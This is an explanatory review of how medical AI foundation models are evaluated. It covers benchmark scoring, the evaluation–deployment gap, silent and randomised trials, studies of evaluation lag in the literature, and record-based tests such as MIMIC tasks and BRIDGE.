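# Medical AI foundation models on benchmarks and in clinical use: usability, safety and validation

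## Medical foundation models, benchmarks and what clinical use adds

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. The term dates from 2021. Most earlier medical AI models did a single job, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and each needed its own hand-labelled data. Early models for classifying skin cancer and diabetic eye disease took almost 130,000 images labelled by clinicians, according to *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. A foundation model learns mostly from unlabelled material, for example by predicting the next word of a text or filling in a masked patch of an image. Adapting it to a new task then takes far fewer labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model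 that reads and writes text. Other foundation models handle images, or images and text together.

These models have four main uses in medicine. Members of the public describe symptoms to a chatbot and ask what to do. Clinicians use clinical decision support, software that gives advice or warnings about a particular patient. Note-writing tools turn a recorded consultation into a draft for the electronic health record (EHR), the software where a clinic stores patient data, notes and orders. Image models help radiologists and pathologists read scans and tissue slides. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* also lists insurance management and "virtual nurses".

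Models that predict well have often failed to improve care. Stanford HAI's article called this gap an "AI chasm" and gave the example of some 593 models for predicting how COVID-19 patients would fare, practically none of which were used in patient care. The article expressed hope that foundation models would narrow the chasm. Leading models now get close to top scores on medical exam questions, but trials with patients and clinicians often find smaller benefits or none. The difference between a model's test score and the result when people use it is usually called the evaluation–deployment gap. How test scores are produced explains part of it.

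### How a benchmark score comes about

McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, define a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure attached. One of the first in medicine, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. An invented question of that type might read:

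> A 34-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain and shortness of breath since this morning. She takes a combined contraceptive pill and flew home from Singapore two days ago. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91%, her lungs are clear, and her left calf is swollen and tender. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Panic attack (B) Pneumonia (C) Pulmonary embolism (D) Strained chest muscle

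The answer key has C, a blood clot in the lung. A program compares the model's letter with the key and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The score is the percentage of questions that match, so 184 matches out of 200 give 92%. Every question counts the same, so missing a blood clot in the lung lowers the score by the same amount as missing a wart.

Benchmarking is cheap, and every model faces identical questions, so a developer can quickly drop candidate models that mistake an embolism for a strained muscle. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks should be used only to find promising models, never to justify putting one into service. Its reason is that many systems that were highly accurate on past data failed in practice, while some with modest scores brought clear clinical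 benefits.

### The same patient outside the exam

At home, the same woman might tell a chatbot that she pulled something in her chest lifting a suitcase. She might not mention the contraceptive pill, because she doesn't think of it as medicine, or her calf symptoms, because she blames them on the cramped seat. She also can't measure her oxygen level. For the exam, a question writer had already picked the few relevant facts out of hundreds, made sure each was true, and included everything needed for the answer. A chatbot has to get those facts by asking her over several turns, and some of her replies may be wrong.

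The exam question ends with the answer C, but the woman at the kitchen table still has to decide whether to go to hospital. She may be reading a list that puts "pulmonary embolism" third, after muscle strain and a chest infection.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts these unstated assumptions by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, including who writes the query, whether it contains all the facts, and whether there is one turn or many. Researchers can check them by comparing benchmark prompts with real conversations, and a better benchmark can remove them. Outcome assumptions concern what follows the conversation, such as whether the user takes the advice and whether the benchmark's measure tracks anyone's health. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark, however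 well made, can settle these, because the answer depends on what people do.

Doctors, like patients, can be the ones who decide what to do with a model's answer. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Later results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this line of work, describes a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI help diagnosed more accurately than doctors with conventional resources. In that trial, though, doctors using the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

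### Four things a score leaves out

Usability is how well the intended users can get the right result from a system in their own setting. The standards body ISO defines it in terms of "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use" (quoted in the *Usability* entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency). ISO (2018) treats usability as an outcome of use, so it cannot be assessed by testing the model alone. Usability clearly failed in an Oxford trial with members of the public, where chatbots alone identified the relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in about 34%.

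Clinical validation is evidence that a system works for its intended use with real patients and clinicians. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, distinguishes it from analytical validation. Analytical validation tests whether the software turns its input into accurate and reliable output, while clinical validation tests whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population during care. A benchmark score is relevant to analytical validation. The distinction remains useful, although the document has no legal force and the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its own guidance of the same title on 7 January 2026, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) from the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

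A sepsis alarm from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, shows how a model can rank patients well and still give mostly false alerts. The alarm is a single-purpose predictor, not a foundation model, but the same arithmetic applies to any warning system. According to *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a 2026 study in several centres found that the alarm's second version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. This can happen because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have it, and that an alarm catches 24 of them but also goes off for a tenth of the other 970. Staff then receive 121 alerts, of which 97 are false, and have good reason to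 start ignoring them.

Interoperability is the ability of a system to exchange and correctly use data with health record and other hospital software. *Sec. 4003. Interoperability* of the US 21st Century Cures Act adds that this must happen "without special effort on the part of the user". A small mismatch can make a model fail. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a single-purpose model they built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery, and which would recover without it. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

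The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney moved the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The original test could not have revealed this problem because its images came from the same batch as the training set.

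Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, describes two failures of calibration: over-trust, where clinicians accept bad advice, and under-trust, where they habitually dismiss good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) observed over-trust in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw an LLM assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the assistant's help, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

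The harm was concentrated in cases where wrong advice looked well sourced. When the doctor was initially right and the assistant was wrong, doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one citation seemed to support the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support in the citations. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It also counts against the hope that citations would keep doctors alert.

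Trusting a model can also turn out well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's wrong output led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The rate was low in large part because the model was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists had few chances to be misled.

### The ladder of evidence

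Researchers can test for each of these properties, but the tests get progressively more expensive. McKinney and colleagues describe a six-level hierarchy that runs from benchmarks on past data, through silent use, to randomised comparison with routine care.

| Rung | Set-up | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A written question with a fixed answer | Whether the model has the medical knowledge | Whether it copes with missing or false facts |
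| Record-based test | Records of past patients, cut off at the moment of decision | Whether it copes with real, untidy data | What anyone would do with the output |
| Simulated user | An actor or a second model plays the patient | Whether it gathers facts over several turns | Whether real people would reply that way |
| Real user | People use the model on written or real cases | What users get out of it | Effects on health, where the cases are invented |
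| Silent trial | The model runs on live patient data and clinicians do not see the output | Whether data links work and accuracy holds on today's patients | Whether clinicians would act well on the output |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the tool | Whether the tool changes care or health in that setting | Whether the effect carries over to other hospitals or later models |

Even the most basic tests can mislead about what they are meant to measure. If published questions end up in a model's training data, the model may answer them from memory. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) warns that a model can solve certain image questions from the text alone, so good scores on them overstate its ability to interpret images. Patient records can also reveal the answer. If the record of a patient with suspected sepsis already lists the antibiotics a doctor ordered, the model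 can infer the diagnosis from the treatment.

Simulated users make long conversations cheap to test, but McKinney and colleagues note that the simulation typically needs separate validation. A model playing a patient may be more articulate and forthcoming than a real patient.

The later stages of evaluation are only loosely ordered. A study of real users often relies on vignettes, which are written cases used in place of patients, while a silent trial runs the model on real patients' data without any users. *DEPLOYR*, a description of software for running models inside a hospital's record system, recommends silent trials for checking that the data connections work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent trials still vary and lack a common standard, so two such trials may have checked quite different things.

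### Reading a trial result

If doctors choose whether to use an AI tool, those who use it may be keener than those who don't, and a comparison of the two groups will partly measure that keenness. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a small randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six vignettes. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice into which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors offered the ordinary advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those offered the advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage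 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The range from 8.3 to 19.7 excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The range is also wide, as expected with 44 doctors.

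Many trials report an odds ratio instead of a difference. Odds set successes against failures. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors' final answers were right 87.7% of the time when they judged that a citation supported the assistant's answer, and 65.5% of the time when they saw no support:

- odds with support: 87.7 ÷ 12.3 = 7.13
- odds without support: 65.5 ÷ 34.5 = 1.90
- odds ratio: 7.13 ÷ 1.90 = 3.75

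The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.48 to 5.67, which excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference. Supported answers were 1.34 times as likely to be right (87.7% against 65.5%); the odds ratio of 3.75 is often misread as this ratio of probabilities. The result does not prove that citations caused the improvement, because convincing sources were not assigned to questions at random, and the questions that had them may have been easier.

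Trials sometimes have to randomise whole groups instead of individual patients, because a doctor who uses a tool for one patient may apply what she learned from it to the next, who was supposed to be treated without it. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning all the patients of one clinician, ward or hospital together. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls this design the gold standard for decision support. However, patients of the same clinician receive similar care, so a thousand patients randomised in clusters provide less statistical information than a thousand randomised individually.

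Researchers' choice of outcome matters as much as their method of assignment. A process outcome measures how clinicians gave care, such as the time until a sepsis patient's first antibiotic. A patient outcome measures what happened to the patient, such as death or days in intensive care. Improving the first may not improve the second, since giving antibiotics an hour sooner may not reduce deaths. A proxy outcome stands in for the result of interest, as when researchers use a reviewer's rating of a treatment plan instead of measuring recovery. Scores on vignettes, as in the Pakistani trial, are also proxies. McKinney and colleagues describe the choice between process and patient outcomes as a trade-off, because process measures are easier to trace to the tool, while deaths have many possible causes but matter far more.

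## Why research concentrates on benchmark datasets

Most published research on medical LLMs uses no data from real patients. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 papers that appeared between January 2023 and June 2026. The researchers searched PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, pairing AI terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT" with 14 lists of medical terms, each for one subject such as triage or imaging. The searches returned 19,406 records. The researchers removed duplicates and papers with missing or unsuitable dates, then used a program to sort the rest by fixed rules. Nobody read the full papers; the program took each paper's study design from PubMed's labels and looked for model names and themes in the title and abstract.

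Output grew from 52 papers in the first quarter to 2,346 in the last. Only 296 papers (2.5%) counted as "trial-grade", meaning their design was randomised, controlled or prospective (following patients forward in time). Of these, 84 were randomised trials, 4 other clinical trials and 208 observational studies. The category is generous because the program included anything that PubMed labels an observational or multicentre study, even if the researchers only looked back at old records.

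In other respects, 2.5% may be too low. PubMed's indexers sometimes add design labels late or not at all, and the 11,628 papers include reviews and commentaries, which could never have been trials. But even if reviews and commentaries made up half of all the papers, the trial-grade share of the rest would still be only about 5%.

Studies that aren't trials include more than benchmark tests. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, sorted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies by the material they used. Of these, 37% used exam-style tasks, 40% used simulated scenarios and 23% used real patient data. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real patient data were randomised trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues probably found more trials because their search ran nine months longer and they did not require real patient data, so their count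 can include trials with written cases, such as the one in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning.

A PubMed search also misses much of computer scientists' work. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review that searched five databases, drew 72.1% of its 25,156 initial hits from the preprint server arXiv and 4.8% from PubMed. Many of those hits were probably off topic. But machine-learning researchers often post new benchmarks on arXiv, so a count that included it would likely show an even smaller share of trials.

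### The age of the tested models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' main measure is evaluation lag, the number of quarters between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

Some of that rise would have happened whatever researchers did at the margin. A discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter, so anyone who keeps testing it falls further behind. The authors therefore calculated how the lag would have grown if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families. It would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter, compared with the 0.329 they observed:

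1 − (0.329 ÷ 0.753) = 0.56

Researchers' moves to newer models thus cancelled about 56% of the ageing (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%).

Randomised trials tested particularly old models. The median trial evaluated a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for preprints. After adjustment for publication date, the models in trials were 4.6 quarters older at publication than those in other empirical studies. In a second analysis, which used means instead of medians, the difference was only 1.6 quarters and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

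Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials lag behind current models because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time. Of the 58 randomised trials that name a model, 36 (62%) named only families whose developers had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 named a current family, and their lag differed from that of other studies by only 0.02 quarters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers pick the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through.

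The way lag was measured makes this conclusion doubtful. The program assigns each paper the latest release in the model family it names, whichever version the researchers used. If a trial of the original GPT-4, released in early 2023, is published in spring 2026, the program treats it as a test of GPT-4.1, released in spring 2025, and records a lag of 4 quarters instead of the true 13. A quick test of GPT-4.1 published in the same month also gets a lag of 4 quarters. Among current model families, slow trials can therefore look as up to date as fast studies.

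The discontinued group has the opposite problem. A trial that began in 2023 with the then most popular model and took two years to publish may be in that group because it was slow. The program also counts "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which was last released in early 2023. ChatGPT has since run on many newer models. Under the published search patterns, even "ChatGPT-4" on its own counts as GPT-3.5, because the pattern for GPT-4 requires "GPT" to start a word. Half of the 58 trials gave no model version, so some of the 36 "discontinued" trials may have used newer models.

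The time clinical trials take is probably one reason research concentrates on benchmark datasets. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the paper appeared eleven months later, in June 2026. According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a newer model family usually replaces an older one in less time than that, after six to nine months.

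The evidence for the overall rise in lag is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Lag can be computed for only 5,775 papers, about half of the total, because the others have no datable model in the title or abstract. Coverage is also uneven, ranging from 87% of comparative evaluations to 36% of preprints and 27% of reviews. But lag grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among papers that named a current model family, where the mislabelling of ChatGPT matters much less.

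### A technical literature and a governance literature

The program also tagged each paper with any of 18 themes and measured how often each pair appeared in the same paper, compared with chance. The themes formed two groups of nine. The technical group includes prompting, fine-tuning, reasoning, benchmark validity and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The governance group includes hallucination (made-up facts), calibration, human oversight, privacy, regulation and deployment.

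The strongest link was between hallucination and retrieval, the standard technical remedy for it. Papers mentioned the two together almost four times as often as chance would predict. Every other link of similar strength was within the technical group. Researchers who try to make models more capable and those who study the conditions of their use therefore seem to write largely separate papers. This would help explain why higher benchmark scores are so rarely accompanied by evidence about clinical use.

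However, the tags are crude. The word "bias" puts a paper under equity, even when it appears in "risk of bias", a standard phrase in systematic reviews. Similarly, "real-world" puts a paper under deployment. The exact boundary between the groups therefore deserves little weight.

Of 678 papers on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, seven had a trial-grade design. Papers on summarising medical conversations had the highest share of any subject, at 5 of 54. The computer scientist Reiter suggests in a blog post, *AI for Healthcare*, that this may be because hospitals find AI easier to deploy for administrative work such as note-writing than for clinical decisions.

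### What eye researchers measured

Reviews of single specialties can go into more detail because the reviewers read the studies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found 187 studies up to November 2024. Two reviewers extracted the data from each study, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Feature of the study | Studies | Share of 187 |
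|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 176 | 94.1% |
| Compared the model with ophthalmologists | 63 | 33.7% |
| Used real patient data | 45 | 24.1% |
| Tested images as well as text | 19 | 10.2% |
| Measured calibration or uncertainty | 5 | 2.7% |
| Took place in a real clinical setting | 4 | 2.1% |

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Eye doctors need this information to decide when to overrule a model, but almost no studies collected it. Few studies tested models on images, which is just as odd in a specialty that depends on photographs and scans of the eye. The figure for real patient data could be somewhat low, since another 48 studies did not make clear where their data came from.

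Even the accuracy results were hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 tests of diagnosis and found an average accuracy of 59.4%, but the results varied far more than chance would explain. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, probably because the sets of questions differed. Benchmarks are meant to make models comparable, which requires researchers to use the same one.

Other specialties look similar. In *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 31 of 60 studies tested models on standardised questions, mostly from training exams and question banks. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 of 31 studies used invented or curated cases.

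### Causes of the concentration

None of these reviews surveyed researchers about why they chose their tests, so most of the evidence on causes is indirect.

Restricted access to patient data is the best documented cause. In a Stanford HAI summary of their study *The shaky foundations of large language models*, Wornow and colleagues (2023) describe their review of more than 80 foundation models built for healthcare. Almost all the language models trained on real clinical notes had used MIMIC-III, a set of about 2 million notes from intensive care at a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They write that this was because MIMIC-III was one of the only public collections of clinical notes. Roughly half of the "clinical" language models had not been tested on clinical text.

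Exam questions contain no real patient's medical history, so researchers can share them freely. The scarcity of records probably pushed researchers towards exams, but this is an inference, as Wornow and colleagues documented only the reliance on one hospital's notes. Some newer benchmarks, including BRIDGE, draw on hospital records.

Cost and ethics approval are also likely causes. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models against Australian clinical policy without funding, patients or ethics review. Adding clinicians' scores for comparison would need ethics review first, according to the paper. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) compared prediction algorithms on two public sets of anonymised hospital records, which also needed no ethics approval. These examples show that benchmark research can avoid ethics review, but not that researchers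 chose it for that reason. Reiter's statement that most researchers cannot run proper randomised trials is closer to evidence of motive.

Researchers say they value easy comparison. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, write that benchmarks are attractive because they are standardised, repeatable and cheap, and because doctors already know what it means to pass a licensing exam. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, add that a stable target lets researchers try out changes quickly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) also point to habit. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, they trace competitive benchmarking to mainstream machine learning and call the choice of exam questions arbitrary. Wornow and colleagues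 had similarly said that developers tested earlier models on certain tasks because those tasks were simple to set up.

Trials of medical AI were scarce before LLMs arrived, so the speed of model releases can't have caused the original shortage. Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* summarises a review, completed before ChatGPT's release, that found only 41 randomised trials comparing AI tools with standard care. Researchers had published more than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine in the preceding decade. Fast releases may discourage trials now, because they can make a finished trial out of date. A report from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society warns that many systems in the literature no longer resemble those in use.

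Publication and marketing rewards are plausible reasons for the focus on benchmarks, but there is little direct evidence for either. High scores make good advertising. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark tied to the note-writing company Knowtex, reports 97.99% "effort reduction" for the system it measures, based on how little clinicians changed AI drafts before signing them. The data come from more than a million real consultations, which makes them far more realistic than exam questions. But a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because she was too busy to check it, and the score counts both as success.

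Incentives can also favour poor results from models. *AusClinBench* discloses that a consultancy advising on clinical AI could profit from the benchmark's visibility. The project would continue only if the models failed, and its author had raised the pass mark, which made failure more likely. This single case is little evidence of how common such incentives are.

There is better evidence that companies can often get regulatory approval without trials. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Researchers found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools. TechTarget reports that the cost of randomised trials is a major problem for young digital health companies, but the US record does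 not support the claim that they need such trials for approval.

A company has little commercial reason to pay for a trial of an LLM if it can sell the product without one, and doctors haven't waited for trials to start using LLMs. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 US doctors, in which 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% used it for direct patient care.

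### Benchmarks as a filter

Haoran Zhang, Hyewon Jeong and colleagues propose in *Position* (ICML 2026) that benchmarks be used only to find candidate models. They call for more prospective studies and for policy changes that would reward such work.

An earlier abstract of *Position* said that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", but the revised abstract makes the stronger claim that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. Better benchmarks could prove the earlier claim wrong, because it is about current ones. The revised claim applies to any benchmark, which fits the argument by Raman and colleagues that no fixed test can determine what people will do with a model's answer.

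Part of their evidence is hard to reconcile with their own proposal. If some models with modest scores have helped patients, as they argue, then a hospital that shortlists only the top scorers will reject useful tools. The hospital could instead set a low minimum score and ignore small differences above it. Reiter takes roughly this view, arguing that benchmarks can screen out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones. The hospital would then reject a model that keeps mistaking blood clots for strained muscles, but it would not prefer a model with 94% to one with 92% because of that difference alone.

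Pollet and McDermott provide some of the best evidence that easily made tests can rank models at all. They rebuilt 12 algorithms that predict events from health records and ran them on records from two sources. For each source, they used ten tasks that experts had designed to be clinically meaningful and ten that a program had generated at random. A random task might be to predict whether an arbitrary billing or laboratory code will appear in a patient's record within an arbitrary number of days.

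They then checked whether the algorithms ranked in the same order across these four settings. The 12 algorithms form 66 pairs, and chance alone would order about half of them the same way in any two settings. Agreement ranged from 76% to 92%. The same algorithm came first in all four settings, and the same three came last. The winner used gradient-boosted trees, a technique at least a decade old, and beat several newer neural networks. A shared benchmark can thus show that a fashionable method is no improvement, which is hard to learn from papers that each use their own data.

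On individual clinical tasks, however, 15% to 17% of the pairwise comparisons went against the overall order, so the best algorithm on average may be the wrong one for a particular task. Pollet and McDermott themselves consider clinically meaningful tasks essential for questions about deployment. They also compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks. The algorithms were not chatbots, and nobody had to understand or act on their answers.

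Harder benchmarks can show developers weaknesses that exam questions miss, without exposing patients to them. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks up to August 2025. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests that imitate practice, such as long conversations or tasks in a simulated record system. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the percentage of multiple-choice answers that are correct and the percentage of points earned on a doctor's marking scheme measure different things. Newer models will also have changed both ranges.

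Benchmarks are also the only practical way to test many models often. *AusClinBench* tested 28 models on the same questions, while a trial with 28 arms would need a very large number of patients. When a supplier updates a model, a hospital can rerun a benchmark within days and look for a sudden drop in performance. Benchmarks therefore complement trials, whose results may no longer apply after the update.

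How well a benchmark filters out weak models depends on the quality of the test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) audited 56 medical benchmarks and found widespread problems, including poor protection against questions leaking into training data and too little attention to whether models recognise their own uncertainty. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* recommends reporting separate scores for separate skills, so that strong recall of facts cannot hide poor reading of images. Leaked questions mainly help weak models pass and seldom make good ones fail. A high score on a leaked test may therefore mean very little, but a low score is still a warning if the answer key is correct.

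## Tests built from hospital records and doctors' real questions

Researchers have tried to make benchmarks more realistic by replacing exam questions with hospital records or with questions that doctors asked at work. These tests can show how well a model handles abbreviations, irrelevant findings and missing facts. Some of the scores have been alarming, partly because of the scoring method.

### Hospital cases in which the model must ask for facts

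Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built an early test of this kind from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the Boston records that many earlier medical models relied on. They chose 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis) or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis). A model was first given the patient's account. It could then request a physical examination, specific blood tests or a scan, and a program returned the result from the patient's record. Once it had enough information, the model gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In an easier version, it received all the findings at the start.

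Data rules at the time barred the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and four models derived from it, some of which had matched ChatGPT on medical licensing exams. On 80 of the cases, with all findings supplied, the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors. Three of the models could also attempt the full task, which required them to gather the findings themselves. This lowered their accuracy by 11 to 13 points, to between 45.5% and 54.9%.

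Some of the errors were elementary. Even when the researchers gave the models the normal range along with the laboratory results, the best model recognised only 70% of the low results as low and 77% of the high ones as high. Small changes in the wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7 points and lowered another's accuracy on cholecystitis by almost 11.

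These results are now mainly of historical interest. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same Munich group, repeated the easier version with newer models. All but the smallest scored 87% to 90%, close to the doctors' 2024 results, although the doctors saw only 80 of the cases.

The group also built a larger test in which models gather the facts, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, including heart attack, pneumonia and blood clots in the lung. A model now has to name the specific examination or test it wants, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage). The larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly. The smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, scored 51%, down from 82% on the version with all findings supplied. Almost a third of its requests were repeats or exceeded the limits. The two versions use different patients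 and diseases, so the drop is not an exact measure of the effect of gathering facts, but it suggests that a model can diagnose well when given all the findings and still do poorly when it has to request them.

The new test is easier than the old one in one important respect, because Schwethelm and colleagues gave the models a list of the 19 possible diagnoses, whereas Hager's team left the question open. They also kept only admissions with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis. Doctors in a real emergency department don't get such a list, and some patients leave without a clear diagnosis.

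Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model reached its answer. When the researchers let Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%, but it ordered fewer tests. For pancreatitis, the relevant tests cover inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and disease severity. With longer reasoning, the model obtained at least one result of each kind for 47% of pancreatitis patients, down from 79%. A model can diagnose pancreatitis correctly without testing how severe it is, but a doctor needs to know the severity to plan treatment.

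### What a score of 44.8 on BRIDGE means

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test of how well models understand clinical text, with 87 tasks from 59 existing datasets in nine languages. Health record notes or published case reports are used in 68 tasks, and online consultations between patients and doctors in the other 19. The researchers tested 95 models. When the models were given instructions but no worked examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored highest with 44.8 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with 44.2 each.

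Wu and colleagues contrast these results with DeepSeek-R1's score of 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and call the discrepancy "sobering". A news article in Medical Economics, *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), attributed both the 92 and the 44.8 to one "highest-performing model" and concluded that it had handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. The two scores belong to different models, though DeepSeek-R1's own 44.2 is barely lower. The conclusion about tasks is a more serious mistake, because 44.8 is an average of several measures, none of which counts tasks handled.

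The best scores for each type of task, again without worked examples, show what goes into the average:

| Task | What the model does | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Decides whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Classification | Picks a label, such as a diagnosis or risk group | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Entity recognition | Finds and labels symptoms, diseases and tests in a note | F1 | 49.4 |
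| Similarity | Judges how close two texts are in meaning | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarisation | Shortens a note | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Event extraction | Finds entities and details such as timing or severity | F1 | 31.8 |
| Question answering | Answers a health question in free text | Word overlap | 18.4 |
| Coding | Matches notes or terms to standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

F1 combines the share of correct items that a model found with the share of its reported items that were correct. In event extraction, a model must get both the entity and the details right.

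Word overlap is a poor guide to the quality of medical advice. Suppose a doctor's reference answer is "Stop taking ibuprofen and see your doctor tomorrow". A model that replies "Don't use any more ibuprofen, and book a GP appointment for the morning" gives the same advice but repeats only two of the eight reference words. The reply "Keep taking ibuprofen and see your doctor tomorrow" repeats seven of them and could harm the patient. BRIDGE's measure also counts word pairs and longer sequences, which would favour the harmful reply even more.

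The 92 and the 44.8 are therefore not comparable. A perfect exam score is 100, but a good doctor answering BRIDGE's free-text questions in her own words would score far lower. How much lower is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not test doctors and list a human baseline as future work. They also acknowledge that averaging different measures may make the overall score inconsistent.

The low score was partly due to prompts that didn't make clear what answers were expected. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models and raised the best overall score to 55.5 (Gemini-1.5-Pro). A hospital using a model for a particular job could also supply such examples.

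BRIDGE is more informative where the task and the measure stay the same. Every model did better on the English version of one inference task than on its full Russian translation. Assigning billing codes also looks like a real weakness. Models still scored around 15 even with worked examples, and a wrong code is an error however the model phrases it.

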